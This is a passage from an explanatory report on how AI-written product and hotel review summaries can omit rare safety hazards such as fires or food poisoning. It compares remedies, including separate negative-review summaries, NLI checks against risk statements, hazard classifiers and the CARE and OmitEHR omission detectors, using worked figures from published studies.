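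The second and third summaries match the reviews' balance of praise and complaints equally well, although only one of them warns of illness. If complaints about the decor already make up the right negative share, adding the food poisoning makes the match worse. The content reward may not help, because if forty guests mention the decor and three mention food poisoning, the summary that mentions the decor will probably seem more similar to the reviews.

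Tripadvisor's summary of the Britannia International had this kind of balance. Its criticisms included "dated" decor, but it gave no hint that guests had called the hotel filthy.

A polarity check can find summaries that are too favorable or too harsh, but someone must still compare the unfavorable sentences with the worst things customers reported. In the example, replacing the complaint about decor with the one about food poisoning would add the warning and keep the polarity at 0.75. To make that choice automatically, a system needs a measure of how serious each complaint is.

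## Summarizing the negative reviews separately

A shop that cannot measure how serious each complaint is can still give complaints a summary of their own. This is sentiment conditioning, one of the two remedies that Malon proposed. As a procedure, it has three steps:

1. Collect the negative material, either every review with one or two stars or every sentence that a classifier labels as unfavorable.
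2. Have a model summarize only that material.
3. Publish the result with the number of reviews it came from and the product's total number of reviews.

Malon mentioned only the selection and the summary, not the counts, but without counts a reader can't tell how many customers complained. He also noted that a shop could calculate opinion prevalence for one sentiment at a time, which would let it score praise and complaints separately.

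### Ten fires in 2,000 reviews

Suppose a charger has 2,000 reviews, 200 of them negative. Ten customers report a fire, eight of them in negative reviews. Fires then appear in 0.5% of all reviews but in 4% of the negative ones. In general:

> share among negative reviews = share among all reviews × (fraction of the reports that are in negative reviews / fraction of all reviews that are negative)

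Here that is 0.5% × 0.8 / 0.1 = 4%, an eightfold increase. The increase is largest for well-liked products. It can reach tenfold if 10% of the reviews are negative, but only twofold if half are.

Sampling only from the negative reviews makes it very unlikely that the summary will miss the fires because none were sampled. A random sample of 100 from all 2,000 reviews would miss every fire about 60% of the time, while a sample of 100 from the 200 negative reviews would miss all eight about 0.3% of the time. A shop could also easily give the model all 200.

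A separate summary of the negative reviews could still leave out the fires, because other complaints are more common. Unhappy customers often have several complaints, and *Analysis of Negative Reviews of Orthopedic Oncology Surgeons* counted 907 in 341 one-star reviews. At that rate, the charger's 200 negative reviews would contain about 530 complaints, and the eight fires would make up only 1.5% of them. Suppose 110 customers complain about late delivery, 95 about the short cable, 80 about the price, 70 that the charger stopped working and 45 about a loose plug. A system that keeps the five most common complaints would leave out the fires unless at least 46 customers reported them. The summary would also still score higher on opinion prevalence without the fires, even if a shop calculated that score for the negative reviews alone.

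At the Riu Palace in Cape Verde, by contrast, 14 of the 32 (44%) one- and two-star reviews that Which? counted over about five months reported serious illness. Illness would fall outside the top five complaints only if five others each appeared in at least 15 reviews. A negative-only summary that chose its themes by frequency would almost certainly have mentioned it.

Summarizing the negative reviews separately is therefore enough when the danger is one of the main reasons customers are unhappy and praise from everyone else has hidden it, but not when a few people report a fire and many more are annoyed about delivery or price. A shop could tell the model to mention any injury or fire, however rare, but then the warning would come mainly from that instruction rather than from separating the reviews. *SUMFORU* (2025), which describes review summaries tailored to each buyer, recommends a separate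 safeguard for hotels and travel, in which fixed rules would search for safety keywords and show an alert whatever the buyer's settings.

### How many negative reviews report a danger

For *Auto-Detection of Safety Issues in Baby Products* (2018), Bleaney, Kuzyk and colleagues read 50 randomly chosen one-star Amazon reviews and found a safety issue in 16%. Because the sample was small, the true figure could be from about 8% to 29%. They counted near misses, injuries from incorrect use and hazards of other products that the reviewer mentioned, but not suspicions without evidence.

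They did not measure the rate for reviews in general. Bhat and Culotta (2017), in *Identifying leading indicators of product recalls from online reviews*, ran a hazard classifier on Amazon reviews of baby products, and it flagged 1.2% of reviews of products with no known recall. If that is close to the true rate, hazards are more than ten times as common in one-star reviews as in reviews overall. The comparison is rough, because the two teams defined hazards differently and the classifier makes mistakes.

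The 16% also covers many products and every type of hazard. One crib's bad reviews might mention a fall, a trapped finger and mold, and a system that sorts complaints by theme could treat these as three rare problems.

Other studies found a smaller effect or a wide range. *An investigation into online videos as a source of safety hazard reports* found safety hazards in 2.9% of YouTube product reviews with negative words in the title or description, compared with 1% of randomly chosen ones. For food, *Study attempts food safety surveillance through text mining* (Food Safety News, 2021) describes a test on more than four million reviews. Ranking by sentiment was 11% to 26% accurate among the top-ranked reviews, compared with 77% to 90% for methods designed to find hazards.

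Those figures make negative sentiment a poor detector of danger. Bleaney and colleagues learned from the US Consumer Product Safety Commission that its investigators could not tolerate more than 50% false alarms, but 84% of one-star reviews would be false alarms. An AI summarizer can tolerate far more irrelevant reviews because it can read 200 in seconds, but it still has to pick out the few that matter. Still, *Automated extraction of product feedback from online reviews* (2019) found that adding star ratings to a list of hazard words improved the prediction of which reviews discussed safety hazards.

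### Selecting by stars or by sentence

Star ratings are a good guide to a review's overall tone. For *Public Perception of Health Care Before, During, and After COVID-19*, a researcher read 300 reviews and labeled each as positive, negative or neutral. The labels closely matched the star ratings, with a kappa of 0.84, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the agreement expected by chance.

But a positive review can mention a danger in passing. A customer might give five stars to a charger that "works great, though it did scorch the carpet once." Selecting only reviews with low star ratings would miss this one, just as it misses two of the ten fires in the example.

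Bhat and Culotta found that recalled baby products averaged 3.8 stars, compared with 4.1 for other baby products, and that nearly half of the recalled products' reviews gave five stars. They concluded that ratings alone are not enough to identify hazardous products. Scientific American reported the same caveat about recalled foods. Neither result shows how often people who report an injury give a high rating, because most buyers of a recalled product may never encounter the defect. Bhat and Culotta expected reviews that mention hazards to have few stars.

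Selecting by sentence could catch the scorched carpet, but it also collects small complaints from satisfied customers. Suppose 600 of the charger's 1,800 other reviews include one complaint each, and two of those complaints are about a fire. Adding them to the 530 complaints in the negative reviews gives about 1,130 complaints, ten of them about a fire. The selection now includes every fire, but fires make up 0.9% of the complaints, down from 1.5%.

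A sentence can also change its meaning when a program takes it out of context. In the first charger example, one customer contrasted the new charger with an old one that got dangerously hot. A sentiment classifier might select only the sentence about the old charger, and the summary could then blame the new one for overheating. Bhat and Culotta's classifier raised false alarms over reviews like this, which describe another product's hazard to praise the one under review. Keeping the neighboring sentences would help. A classifier might also miss a real hazard by labeling "We spent the night in the hospital" neutral, because the sentence expresses no opinion.

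To summarize negative reviews separately, Wayfair could collect the opinions that the system built by Boytsov and colleagues already labels as negative or mixed, without training another classifier. However, the system is limited to five aspects per review, so it could miss a danger in a long list of complaints.

### Summaries with pros and cons

Asking the model for a list of pros and cons is a milder form of sentiment conditioning, because the model may still read favorable and unfavorable reviews together but has to write something under "cons." Two large datasets show how well models do this.

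*Learning Opinion Summarizers by Selecting Informative Reviews* (Bražinskas, Lapata and Titov, 2021) introduced AmaSum, a dataset covering more than 31,000 Amazon products with an average of 326 reviews each. Professional reviewers had written a verdict, pros and cons for every product. The cons averaged 18 words, compared with 40 for the pros, probably because most of the products had high ratings.

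The researchers used AmaSum to train SelSum, a system that chooses ten reviews and summarizes them. They compared it with versions that chose reviews differently, and crowdworkers checked the summaries of 50 products for support in the reviews:

| How the system chose reviews | Pros with no support | Cons with no support |
|---|---|---|
| At random, in training and in use | 32% | 70% |
| At random in training, by SelSum's selector in use | 26% | 69% |
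| By word overlap with the professional summary in training | 17% | 39% |
| By SelSum's selector throughout | 12% | 32% |

Even the best system invented almost a third of its cons. Training on random reviews was especially harmful because they often did not mention the faults the professionals had listed, so the model learned to write cons without evidence. Giving that model better reviews afterward hardly helped. These are small models from 2021, but any system that must fill in a list of cons is at risk of inventing some. A shop should let the model leave the list empty and should check every item against the reviews.

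SelSum's method of choosing reviews doesn't favor reports of danger either. It learns to pick reviews that resemble professional ones, and a professional who tested one charger probably didn't see it catch fire. The dataset also excludes reviews of fewer than 10 or more than 120 words, which would remove both "Caught fire, avoid" and a long account of the fire. In a published example, the only con listed for a hummingbird feeder is that its lid is flimsy and it is less durable than some other models.

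Nayeem and Rafiei (2024), in *LFOSum*, built a similar dataset for 500 hotels. It pairs about 1,500 Tripadvisor reviews per hotel with pros and cons by professional inspectors from the website Oyster. The researchers gave three language models as many of the reviews as they could read and measured the word overlap between the models' lists and the inspectors' (ROUGE-1, out of 100):

| Model | Pros | Cons |
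|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o mini | 29.9 | 15.7 |
| Claude 3 Haiku | 30.7 | 20.2 |
| Gemini 1.5 Flash | 31.5 | 17.8 |

Nayeem and Rafiei suggest that the models have trouble finding a few complaints among so many favorable reviews, but that may be only part of the reason. In their follow-up paper, *OpinioRAG*, they scored the review sentences that best matched each of the inspectors' statements. The sentences scored 50.5 for pros but only 39.9 for cons, so even an ideal search would do worse on cons. Inspectors may notice drawbacks that guests describe differently or don't mention.

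The follow-up also offers some support for selecting material before summarizing it. When GPT-4o mini received all the reviews and a list of topics, it scored 30.0 for pros and 19.0 for cons. When a search program first picked out ten sentences on each topic, the scores rose to 35.9 and 30.6, a gain almost twice as large for cons as for pros. But the program selected sentences by topic, not by sentiment, and the topics came from the inspectors' own lists, which a shop would not have.

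A model could identify the topic and still miss the problem. The models' statements matched the tone of the inspectors' statements for 79% to 92% of the pros but only 45% to 58% of the cons. To improve the cons, the researchers suggest prioritizing reviews with low star ratings, a form of sentiment conditioning, but they left this for future work. Newer models may also find buried complaints more reliably.

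A model may also fail to summarize negative reviews because of its safety mechanism. Gemini 1.5 Flash returned usable lists for only 372 of the 500 hotels when it could choose their length. Nayeem and Rafiei traced this to its safety mechanism, which reacted to sensitive or inappropriate text in the reviews. Turning off the adjustable filters did not solve the problem. A batch of only negative reviews would probably contain more such text, including accounts of harassment or injury. A shop should therefore treat a missing summary as a reason to read the reviews, not as a sign that there were no complaints.

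### Stating the counts

A seller could object that a summary of nothing but complaints makes any product look bad. "Customers report late deliveries, short cables and fires" would describe a charger with 200 negative reviews out of 2,000 just as well as one with 200 out of 210. Counts remove that ambiguity:

Of 2,000 reviews, 200 give one or two stars. Of these, 110 complain about late delivery, 95 about the short cable and 8 about a fire.

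A buyer can now see that 90% of reviewers gave at least three stars and that only eight reported a fire. But that count is too low, because reviews with higher ratings mention two other fires. A shop that gives a count of hazard reports should search all the reviews.

Buyers also can't tell from the count how likely a fire is. Ten fire reports in 2,000 reviews do not mean that one charger in 200 catches fire, because most buyers never write a review, and someone whose charger burned may be more likely to write one than someone whose charger works.

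Even the number of reviews can be ambiguous. In the study of surgeons, 524 of the 908 one-star reviews had no comment, and the researchers excluded a few others, which left 341. A complaint that appeared in 34 of them would account for 10% of the classified reviews but less than 4% of all the one-star reviews. The number of reports may also differ from the number of victims, because a single review can describe a whole family falling ill.

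Finally, a count shows how common a complaint is, not how serious it is. Eight fires look like a minor issue when they are listed after 110 late deliveries. Putting the fires first would make them harder to overlook.

### The missing experiment

There appears to be no published test of whether summarizing negative reviews separately makes a summary more likely to mention safety complaints. The closest evidence is the 50 one-star reviews that Bleaney and colleagues read, but these show only what a model would be given, not what it would write.

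*Injury prevention for older adults* provides 1,966 labeled reviews of products intended for older people, half of which report a safety concern. A researcher could use them to test whether summarizing negative reviews separately preserves safety warnings. Each test set would mix ten of these reports with 1,990 harmless reviews of the same type of product. The reports need to be diluted because even an ordinary summary should mention safety concerns when half the reviews report one. A model would then separately summarize the full set, the reviews with one or two stars, and the unfavorable sentences, and the researcher would record how often each summary mentioned the danger. The dataset has enough reports for up to 98 such sets, depending on how many reports cover each type of product.

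## Testing each review against statements of specific hazards

Even among complaints alone, a few fires can lose out to hundreds of late deliveries. Malon's other proposal avoids that competition by looking for each hazard directly, which a shop could do in five steps:

1. List the ways this type of product has hurt people, using recall notices and injury reports.
2. Turn each one into a risk statement, such as "The charger caught fire."
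3. Give an NLI model every review as the premise and every risk statement as the hypothesis.
4. Flag a review if its probability of entailing any of the statements is above a chosen threshold.
5. Have a stronger model or a person read the flagged reviews and confirm or reject each one.

With 5,000 reviews and 20 risk statements, step 3 takes 100,000 comparisons. Each new review then adds only 20.

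### Writing the risk statements

The US Consumer Product Safety Commission (CPSC) publishes the reasons for its recalls, and its website SaferProducts.gov publishes complaints from consumers. Recall notices usually describe what could happen, while reviewers describe what did happen, so the wording needs some adjustment. Bhat and Culotta matched recall notices for baby products with Amazon reviews that customers had posted earlier. The table shows three of their examples, with invented risk statements:

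| Recall notice | Risk statement | What the earlier review reported |
|---|---|---|
| The front wheel assembly of a stroller can break, and the child can fall | "The front of the stroller collapsed." | The front collapsed after two pins popped out |
| The adaptor that connects a car seat to a stroller can crack | "The car seat was unstable on the stroller." | The seat was wobbly and seemed dangerous |
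| A baby can shift to one side of a swing and get trapped | "The baby slid to one side of the swing." | The reviewer's daughter often ended up crumpled on one side |

The stroller review appeared 592 days before the recall and the swing review 136 days before. The girl in the swing review had only slid sideways, so the obvious risk statement, "A baby was trapped in the swing", wouldn't match it. Checking reviews against a list that includes the events leading up to an injury can reveal a danger before anyone is hurt.

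One hazard may also need several statements. "I woke up to smoke and a melted plug" doesn't strictly entail "The charger caught fire", so the list should include "The charger gave off smoke" and "The charger melted."

### Ten true reports in 5,000 reviews

Serious complaints can make up only about 0.2% of reviews, which would be ten reports of fire among a charger's 5,000 reviews. *Using Online Reviews by Restaurant Patrons to Identify Unreported Cases* (Harrison, Jorder and colleagues, 2014) describes how New York City's health department worked with Columbia University and Yelp to search about 294,000 restaurant reviews for food poisoning. Software picked out 893 reviews for an epidemiologist to read, and 499 of those, or 0.17% of all the reviews, described an event consistent with foodborne illness.

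Now suppose a test has a recall of 80% and a specificity of 80%, meaning that it correctly leaves alone 80% of harmless reviews. This is roughly how accurate the best check was on Malon's review data. It finds eight of the ten fires, but it also flags 20% of the 4,990 harmless reviews. The table compares it with two better tests:

| Recall | False-positive rate | Fires found | False alarms | Precision |
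|---|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | 20% | 8 | 998 | 0.8% |
| 90% | 0.5% | 9 | 25 | 26% |
| 90% | 0.1% | 9 | 5 | 64% |

At 30 seconds per review, a person would need more than eight hours to read everything the first test flagged and 17 minutes to read what the second flagged. Almost all of the improvement comes from the lower false-positive rate. Raising the first test's recall to 100% would find two more reviews reporting fires but leave all 998 false alarms.

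Whether 26% precision is good enough depends on who reads the results. It means 74% of alarms are false, which exceeds the CPSC's limit of 50%, but a former Health Canada investigator told Bleaney and colleagues that 10% precision would be enough. To reach 50% precision with 90% recall, the test could raise no more than nine false alarms, a false-positive rate of 0.18%. The New York software's rate was about 0.13%, if it missed few reports, but it looked for only one type of harm.

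A longer list of risk statements produces more false alarms. If each of 20 statements wrongly matches 0.5% of harmless reviews, and the errors are independent, about 9.5% of harmless reviews will match at least one, giving 476 false alarms instead of the 25 from a single statement. The same confusing reviews would probably match several statements, so the total would be lower, but the shop should still measure the false-positive rate for the whole list.

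The confirmation step can remove most of the false alarms. If a stronger model keeps 95% of the true reports and 5% of the false alarms, it would keep eight or nine fire reports and about one false alarm from the second test's 34 flagged reviews. From the first test's flagged reviews, it would keep seven or eight fire reports and 50 false alarms. These figures assume that the two models make unrelated mistakes, but a sentence that confuses a small model may also confuse a larger one.

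To choose a threshold, the shop needs known hazard reports to measure recall and ordinary reviews to measure false alarms. Malon's threshold of 0.04 would be a bad starting point, because he chose it to recognize loose support for common opinions. The shop needs many ordinary reviews to estimate the false-positive rate precisely. If a test wrongly flags five out of 1,000, the true rate could be from about 0.2% to 1.2%, or between 8 and 58 false alarms in the charger's reviews.

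### Sentences that cause errors

Some sentences are hard to compare with "The charger caught fire":

| Review | Difficulty | Does it report a fire in this charger? |
|---|---|---|
| "Two years of daily use and it has never caught fire." | Negation | No |
| "It gets so hot I'm scared it will catch fire." | Feared event | No, but it reports overheating |
| "My last charger caught fire, so I bought this one." | Another product | No |
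| "My neighbor says hers caught fire." | Secondhand report | Possibly, if she has the same model |
| "This charger is fire!" | Slang | No |
| "There was smoke, then flames coming out of the plug." | Different wording | Yes |

Older classifiers made several of these mistakes. Bleaney and colleagues' system wrongly flagged a review whose author had washed and dried a product and "never had mold". Its features were single words and pairs of neighboring words, so it included "never had" and "had mold" but nothing that joined "never" to "mold". An NLI model processes the whole text and should handle this better, though a shop would still need to test it.

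A review that expresses worry about a product without reporting harm can count as either a false alarm or a missed hazard, depending on how a hazard report is defined. Bleaney and colleagues counted "I am really concerned this odor is toxic" as a false alarm because the reviewer offered no evidence of harm. Bhat and Culotta counted remarks such as "it seems flimsy" as hazards that their system had missed. A shop has to decide whether such reviews are hazard reports before it measures accuracy, or two people labeling the same reviews will give different answers.

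Naming the product in the risk statement may help when a review mentions another product. For example, "The Acme 20-watt charger caught fire" is less likely than "The product caught fire" to be matched to a review about a fire in the buyer's old charger. The model also needs the whole review to identify which charger a sentence is about.

Slang and unusual spelling may be less of a problem for large language models. *Review GIDE* (Laurence, Harris and colleagues, 2025), a study by researchers at the UK Health Security Agency, used Meta's Llama 3.3 to find reports of stomach illness in restaurant reviews. The model correctly classified 91.2% of reviews in conventional English and 91.3% of those with slang or nonstandard spelling. Changing "he" to "she" or "wife" to "girlfriend" also made almost no difference. But the study didn't separately test slang that sounds like a hazard, such as "This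 charger is fire!"

Even when a review is correctly flagged, the customer may have blamed the wrong thing. Laurence and colleagues point out that stomach infections can take from a few hours to several days to cause symptoms, so a diner may blame the last restaurant they visited instead of the one that made them ill. The NLI verdict shows only that the customer reported an illness. Someone would have to investigate to find the cause.

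Showing which sentence triggered a flag helps the person confirming the review. *Weakly Supervised Attention Networks for Fine-Grained Opinion Mining and Public Health* (2019) notes that reviews mentioning food poisoning often contain many unrelated sentences, and that epidemiologists spend a lot of time reading them. It recommends marking the relevant passages as well as reducing false alarms.

### Hazards that nobody listed

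The search can still miss a hazard that isn't on the list. One of Bhat and Culotta's examples is a baby's activity center that the manufacturer recalled in 2002 because its toy track could break and leave sharp edges or small parts. A review from 117 days before the recall mentioned a broken part with sharp edges. It also said that the reviewer's son got his head stuck, and that paramedics came and someone had to cut the walker to free him. A search using risk statements based on the recall notice would have found the sharp edges but not the trapped head.

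A few broad statements can catch some of these cases. "Someone needed medical help because of the product" would match the activity center review even if no one had thought to list a trapped head as a hazard. But broad statements may raise more false alarms, and they won't match a review that describes a near miss.

A language model could also suggest additions to the list. *How good are large language models at product risk assessment?* (2025) studied models such as ChatGPT on tasks that included identifying how six consumer products could fail. Such suggestions could be particularly useful for new products, which have no recall history. They don't all have to be right, because a statement about a hazard that never happens will have no true matches, but each added statement creates more false alarms.

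People should also read a sample of the negative reviews from time to time and add any new hazards to the list. A separate summary of the negative reviews can help, because it can include hazards that are not on the list.

### Hazard detectors before large language models

Researchers searched reviews for dangerous products long before Malon's proposal. Some used lists of "smoke words", which tend to appear in reports of danger. According to Bhat and Culotta, one such system searched reviews of toys, but only 16 of its 100 highest-ranked reviews mentioned an injury. Word lists ignore context, so they can't distinguish a child "screaming in pain" from one "screaming with delight", to use Bleaney and colleagues' examples.

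No one labeled reviews to train Bhat and Culotta's 2017 system. The researchers used 2,010 complaints about children's products from SaferProducts.gov as examples of hazards and 20,000 five-star Amazon reviews of baby products as examples of harmless text, assuming that few of those reviews would report an injury.

The complaints covered a different mix of products from the reviews, which skewed the first version of the classifier. Many complaints were about cribs and diapers, so it learned to treat "crib" and "Pampers" as signs of danger. To correct this, the researchers ran it on all 915,446 baby-product reviews and checked how often it flagged reviews containing each term. It flagged 29% of reviews with "very dangerous" but only 3% of those with "crib". They then retrained it with more emphasis on terms like "very dangerous". The new version also gave weight to "emergency room", "swallow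 it" and "got stuck", which could point to hazards that nobody had listed.

The researchers tested the system on 448 reviews that they had labeled by hand, 97 of which reported a hazard. Its precision was 85.8% and its recall 82.8%. Precision would be much lower on ordinary reviews, because far fewer of them report hazards. The figures imply a false-positive rate of about 3.8%, or around 190 false alarms in the charger's 5,000 reviews. The rate on ordinary reviews may be lower, because the researchers found some of the test reviews by searching for words like "dangerous", and such reviews are harder to judge. The system flagged only 1.2% of ordinary reviews, which also suggests a lower rate.

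Bhat and Culotta also reported that the system flagged at least one review before the recall for 45% of the recalled products they studied. This is limited evidence of early warning, because many products that weren't recalled would also have had a flagged review. The 86 recalled products averaged about 85 reviews each. If the system flagged 1.2% of reviews at random, a product with 85 reviews would have a 64% chance of at least one flag. The actual chance would be lower because flags cluster on certain products, but the researchers didn't report it. Better evidence is that the system flagged 2.8% of reviews of recalled products, more than twice the rate for other products.

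Reviews may still reveal dangers that regulators haven't heard about. The system flagged 2,840 baby-product reviews from 2013, while SaferProducts.gov had 432 complaints in that category that year. Some of the flags were false, and some customers may have called the CPSC's hotline instead. Complaints also took a median of 30 days to appear on the website, but Amazon published reviews immediately.

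Bleaney and colleagues built their 2018 classifier for baby products from 3,773 labeled reviews, 424 of which mentioned a safety issue. Because those reviews covered few severe hazards, they added complaints and recall descriptions from the United States and Europe. They tried six types of classifier on a random sample of 100,000 other Amazon reviews and read the 50 that each one ranked highest. Logistic regression, a simple method that adds up weighted evidence from words, star ratings and other features, did best, with 33 of its top 50 reviews (66%) mentioning a safety issue.

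This result shows that an investigator who reads only the top of the list will find real reports, but it doesn't show how many remain further down. If 0.2% of the 100,000 reviews mentioned a safety issue, the top 50 would include only 33 of those 200 reviews. In a separate test on the labeled reviews, with a threshold meant to balance precision and recall, the same method found 71% of the true reports, but only 34% of the reviews it flagged were true reports. It wrongly flagged 17% of the harmless reviews. Many of these harmless reviews were of recalled products or had confused earlier versions of the system, so they were probably harder than average to classify.

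Researchers then began to build classifiers on language models already trained on large amounts of text. Boston University's *AI can predict product recalls from customer reviews* (2019) describes how researchers collected nearly 1.3 million Amazon food reviews, 5,149 of them for products recalled between 2012 and 2014. They trained BERT, an early Google language model, on 6,000 reviews that crowdworkers had sorted. They suggested that health departments and food companies use such tools to decide which products to investigate.

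### What newer language models achieve

The closest recent results are for stomach illness and drug side effects rather than fires or broken strollers. Laurence and colleagues began with a keyword search that kept less than 1% of the restaurant reviews in a public Yelp dataset. Experts then helped design rules for labeling about 3,000 of these reviews, 37% of which reported possible stomach illness. The best model, the open-weight Mistral Large, reached 88.5% precision and 94.9% recall when given a written instruction and five examples.

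It wrongly flagged 7.4% of the harmless reviews, but all the harmless reviews tested contained a word related to illness. If a similar keyword search for fires kept 50 of the charger's 5,000 reviews, including all ten true reports, the model would find nine of them and raise about three false alarms, which would satisfy the CPSC's investigators. But the keyword search would discard any report that used none of the listed words, and the researchers didn't measure how often that happened.

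The wording and examples in the instruction also mattered, with the best and worst combinations differing by about 11 percentage points for Mistral Large and 22 for an older version of Llama. A shop should therefore test several instructions on labeled reviews and test again when it changes models. UKHSA, the agency behind the study, says the method could one day help it choose which outbreaks to investigate.

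In *Waldo*, Desai, Tiyyala and colleagues (2025) searched Reddit posts for side effects of cannabis products. They trained RoBERTa, a small language model, using 10,000 posts, 335 of which reported a side effect. It missed 12 of those reports and raised 22 false alarms. GPT-3.5, given the same instructions as the human labelers, missed 163 and raised 401. But the RoBERTa counts cover all 10,000 posts, apparently including those it learned from, which would overstate its accuracy. GPT-3.5 dates from 2023, so its result is weak evidence of how current models would perform.

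Desai and colleagues then ran the trained model on 437,132 new posts, and it flagged 28,832. Two people checked a random sample of 250 flagged posts and confirmed 86%. This implies that the model wrongly flagged about 1% of harmless posts, four times the rate on the original 10,000. Precision remained high because side effects were much more common in these posts than fires would be in charger reviews.

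The published error rates can be applied to the charger's 5,000 reviews with ten true reports:

| Detector | True reports found | False alarms |
|---|---|---|
| Baby products, 2017 | 8 | 190 |
| Baby products, 2018, at the balanced threshold | 7 | 870 |
| Side effects, 2025, GPT-3.5 | 5 | 207 |
| Side effects, 2025, RoBERTa on new posts | Not measured | 49 |
| Stomach illness, 2025, after a keyword search | 9 | 3 |

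The comparison is rough because each team tested its system on a different mix of texts, but it suggests that a first search that needs little computing power, followed by a capable language model, could leave few enough reviews for a person to read. Nobody seems to have published a test of an NLI model with risk statements as that first search. Current language models are much stronger than those in the table, so a shop could also have one compare every review with the whole list of risk statements.

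Some large shops may already have part of such a system. Amazon says it uses machine learning and safety experts to monitor its store for unsafe products, and customer feedback to find problems its other checks missed. A shop with confirmed hazard reports from its safety team could check its summaries against them without searching the reviews again.

### Comparing a confirmed hazard with the summary

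Once someone has confirmed a hazard, the shop can test the summary against the same risk statement. Together with the search of the reviews, this gives four possible results:

| Do the reviews report a fire? | Does the summary mention a fire? | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Yes | Yes | No omission |
| Yes | No | Omission |
| No | Yes | Probable hallucination, or a report that the search missed |
| No | No | Nothing to correct |

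The threshold should be strict here, because accepting a vague sentence would hide an omission. "Some customers mention heat" doesn't entail "The charger caught fire", and a buyer who read only the vaguer sentence might expect nothing worse than a warm plug. A summary that calls the charger "safe and reliable" is worse than one that doesn't mention safety. An NLI model may label that claim a contradiction, which is a good reason to deal with it first.

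Karkehabadi and colleagues' results suggest that a small NLI model may not be reliable enough for this. But checking one summary against three confirmed hazards takes only three comparisons, so the shop can use its best model or have a person do it.

### CARE and its statistical guarantee

Hospitals face a similar problem when AI summarizes patients' records. Two methods from 2026 look for omissions automatically, without a list of specific facts to check. *CARE* (Bedi, Lin and colleagues, 2026) describes one that marks source sentences that are probably both important and missing from the summary. The method also flags unsupported sentences in the summary, using a separate threshold.

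For each source sentence, a language model judges how important it is and how well the summary covers it. The model repeats each judgment five times, and CARE averages the answers to get scores from 0 to 1. It marks a sentence if both of these conditions hold:

> importance ≥ τ
>
> 1 − coverage ≥ γ

Low values of the thresholds τ and γ catch more omissions but give doctors more to read. To choose the values, the researchers used documents in which a stronger model had already labeled the true omissions. They defined the loss for each document as:

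> loss = true omissions that CARE did not mark / all true omissions

A document with no omissions has a loss of 0. The aim was to keep the average loss at or below 15%.

The researchers listed 441 pairs of thresholds in a fixed order, starting with the loosest. For each pair, they tested the hypothesis that the average loss across all such documents was above 15%. A pair passed if the p-value was 5% or less, meaning that losses as low as those observed would be unlikely if the hypothesis were true. They stopped at the first failure, then chose the passing pair that marked the fewest sentences. Fixing the order beforehand matters because someone who tried all 441 pairs and picked the best result could easily pick one that had done well by luck.

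The resulting guarantee is:

> P(average loss ≤ 15%) ≥ 95%

The probability refers to the choice of calibration documents. CARE needs at least 19 of them, because the smallest possible p-value, reached when it misses nothing in *n* documents, is 0.85ⁿ. This is 5.4% for 18 documents and 4.6% for 19.

On five collections of medical and scientific texts, the average loss ranged from 2.0% to 10.4%, well within the limit. CARE found 89% to 92% of the labeled omissions, but it often marked a lot of text. It marked 26% of the source sentences in short radiology reports and 66% in long hospital records (about 236 sentences per patient).

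The researchers also had three clinicians carry out 75 reviews, about half of them with CARE's help. The clinicians highlighted 50.4% of the omissions when working without CARE. In the reviews with CARE, which took about the same time, either they or CARE marked 79.0% of the omissions. The clinicians themselves highlighted 60.3% in those reviews, an increase that could have been due to chance.

The guarantee has limits that would matter for product reviews. It applies only to the average over many documents, not to any particular one, and only when those documents are like the ones used for calibration. It also depends on the labels. When two clinicians labeled the same small set of visit notes, CARE's loss was 6.7% by one clinician's labels and 21.0% by the other's.

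### Adapting CARE to reviews

A shop that used CARE unchanged could get an almost meaningless guarantee. Suppose the summaries omit a hazard for 10% of its products and omit nothing for the other 90%. A system that never marked anything would have a loss of 1 for the first group and 0 for the rest. Its average loss would be 10%, which is below the limit of 15%, so it could pass without finding a single omission.

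The shop could avoid this by calibrating only on products with a known omitted hazard. It would also need to change the following:

- **What counts as important.** CARE treats all important omissions alike, so the 15% that it may miss could include every fire. The shop could count only confirmed hazards as important, or give severe ones more weight, which Bedi and colleagues suggest as future work.
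- **Repeated reports.** If ten reviews report the same type of fire, finding one is enough to show that the summary omitted it. The loss should count types of hazard, not sentences.
- **The limit.** A 15% loss is high for fires or poisoning. A limit of 5% would require at least 59 calibration products, and a limit of 1% would require 299, even if the system missed nothing in any of them.
- **The type of product.** Thresholds from chargers may not work for hotels, so each category needs its own calibration examples.

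Cost could also be a problem. Running CARE on the long hospital records cost about $0.87 per record, or roughly a quarter of a cent per source sentence. At that rate, 5,000 reviews of five sentences each would cost about $60. A cheap search for risk statements could reduce the cost by selecting which reviews to run through CARE, but the calibration would then have to include the search, because the search can also miss reports. Bedi and colleagues found that adding a second threshold without recalibrating raised the average loss to between 18.8% and 49.8%.

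### OmitEHR and learning from past summaries

In *OmitEHR*, Lin, Welch and colleagues (2026) reduced the cost by training a small model to judge importance. They collected records of 5,000 hospital admissions, each with a summary written by a clinician. A language model labeled each of the 2.9 million sentences in the patients' notes by whether its content appeared in the summary. The small model learned from these labels to predict which sentences a clinician would include.

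For a new patient, OmitEHR ranks all the sentences in the notes and keeps the top 100. A large language model then checks whether the AI-written summary covers them, and OmitEHR reports any that are missing. Because the large model checks only those 100 sentences, its cost doesn't grow with the record's length. Checking a summary took 18 to 20 seconds and cost between $0.03 and $0.13, about a sixth of the cost of having a large model judge every sentence.

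Two clinicians reviewed the ten highest-ranked omissions for each of 25 patients, without knowing which method had found them:

| Method | Confirmed by at least one clinician | Confirmed by both |
|---|---|---|
| OmitEHR | 141 of 250 (56%) | 71 of 250 (28%) |
| A large model judging importance | 83 of 250 (33%) | 17 of 250 (7%) |

OmitEHR was clearly better, but the clinicians often disagreed about which omissions mattered. They also saw short AI-written explanations of each candidate, which may have influenced them.

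A shop couldn't simply train such a model on old review summaries, because it would learn to leave fires out. Complaints to safety agencies and reviews that led to an investigation would be better examples, because someone submitted or selected them for the danger they describe. Bhat and Culotta's classifier already learned from such complaints, so a modern version could rank the reviews, and a large model could check the top 100 against the summary. The classifier might also find hazards that no risk statement covers.

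The medical study doesn't show how many omissions OmitEHR missed. Finding out would have required clinicians to read about 580 sentences per patient, which the researchers couldn't afford. A shop could test its own system more cheaply by adding known hazard reports to the reviews of harmless products and counting how many the system misses.

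## Measuring how summaries change what people buy

A missing warning does harm only if buyers rely on the summary. Researchers have measured that reliance in several ways:

| Design | What it can show | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Online experiment: volunteers read randomly assigned texts and answer questions | What people understood and what they would choose | Nobody spends real money |
| Field experiment: a shop shows different versions to randomly chosen customers | What customers actually buy | The shop seldom asks what they understood |
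| Rollout study: researchers compare places or products that have summaries with others that don't | Changes in sales or ratings over months | The two groups may differ in other ways |

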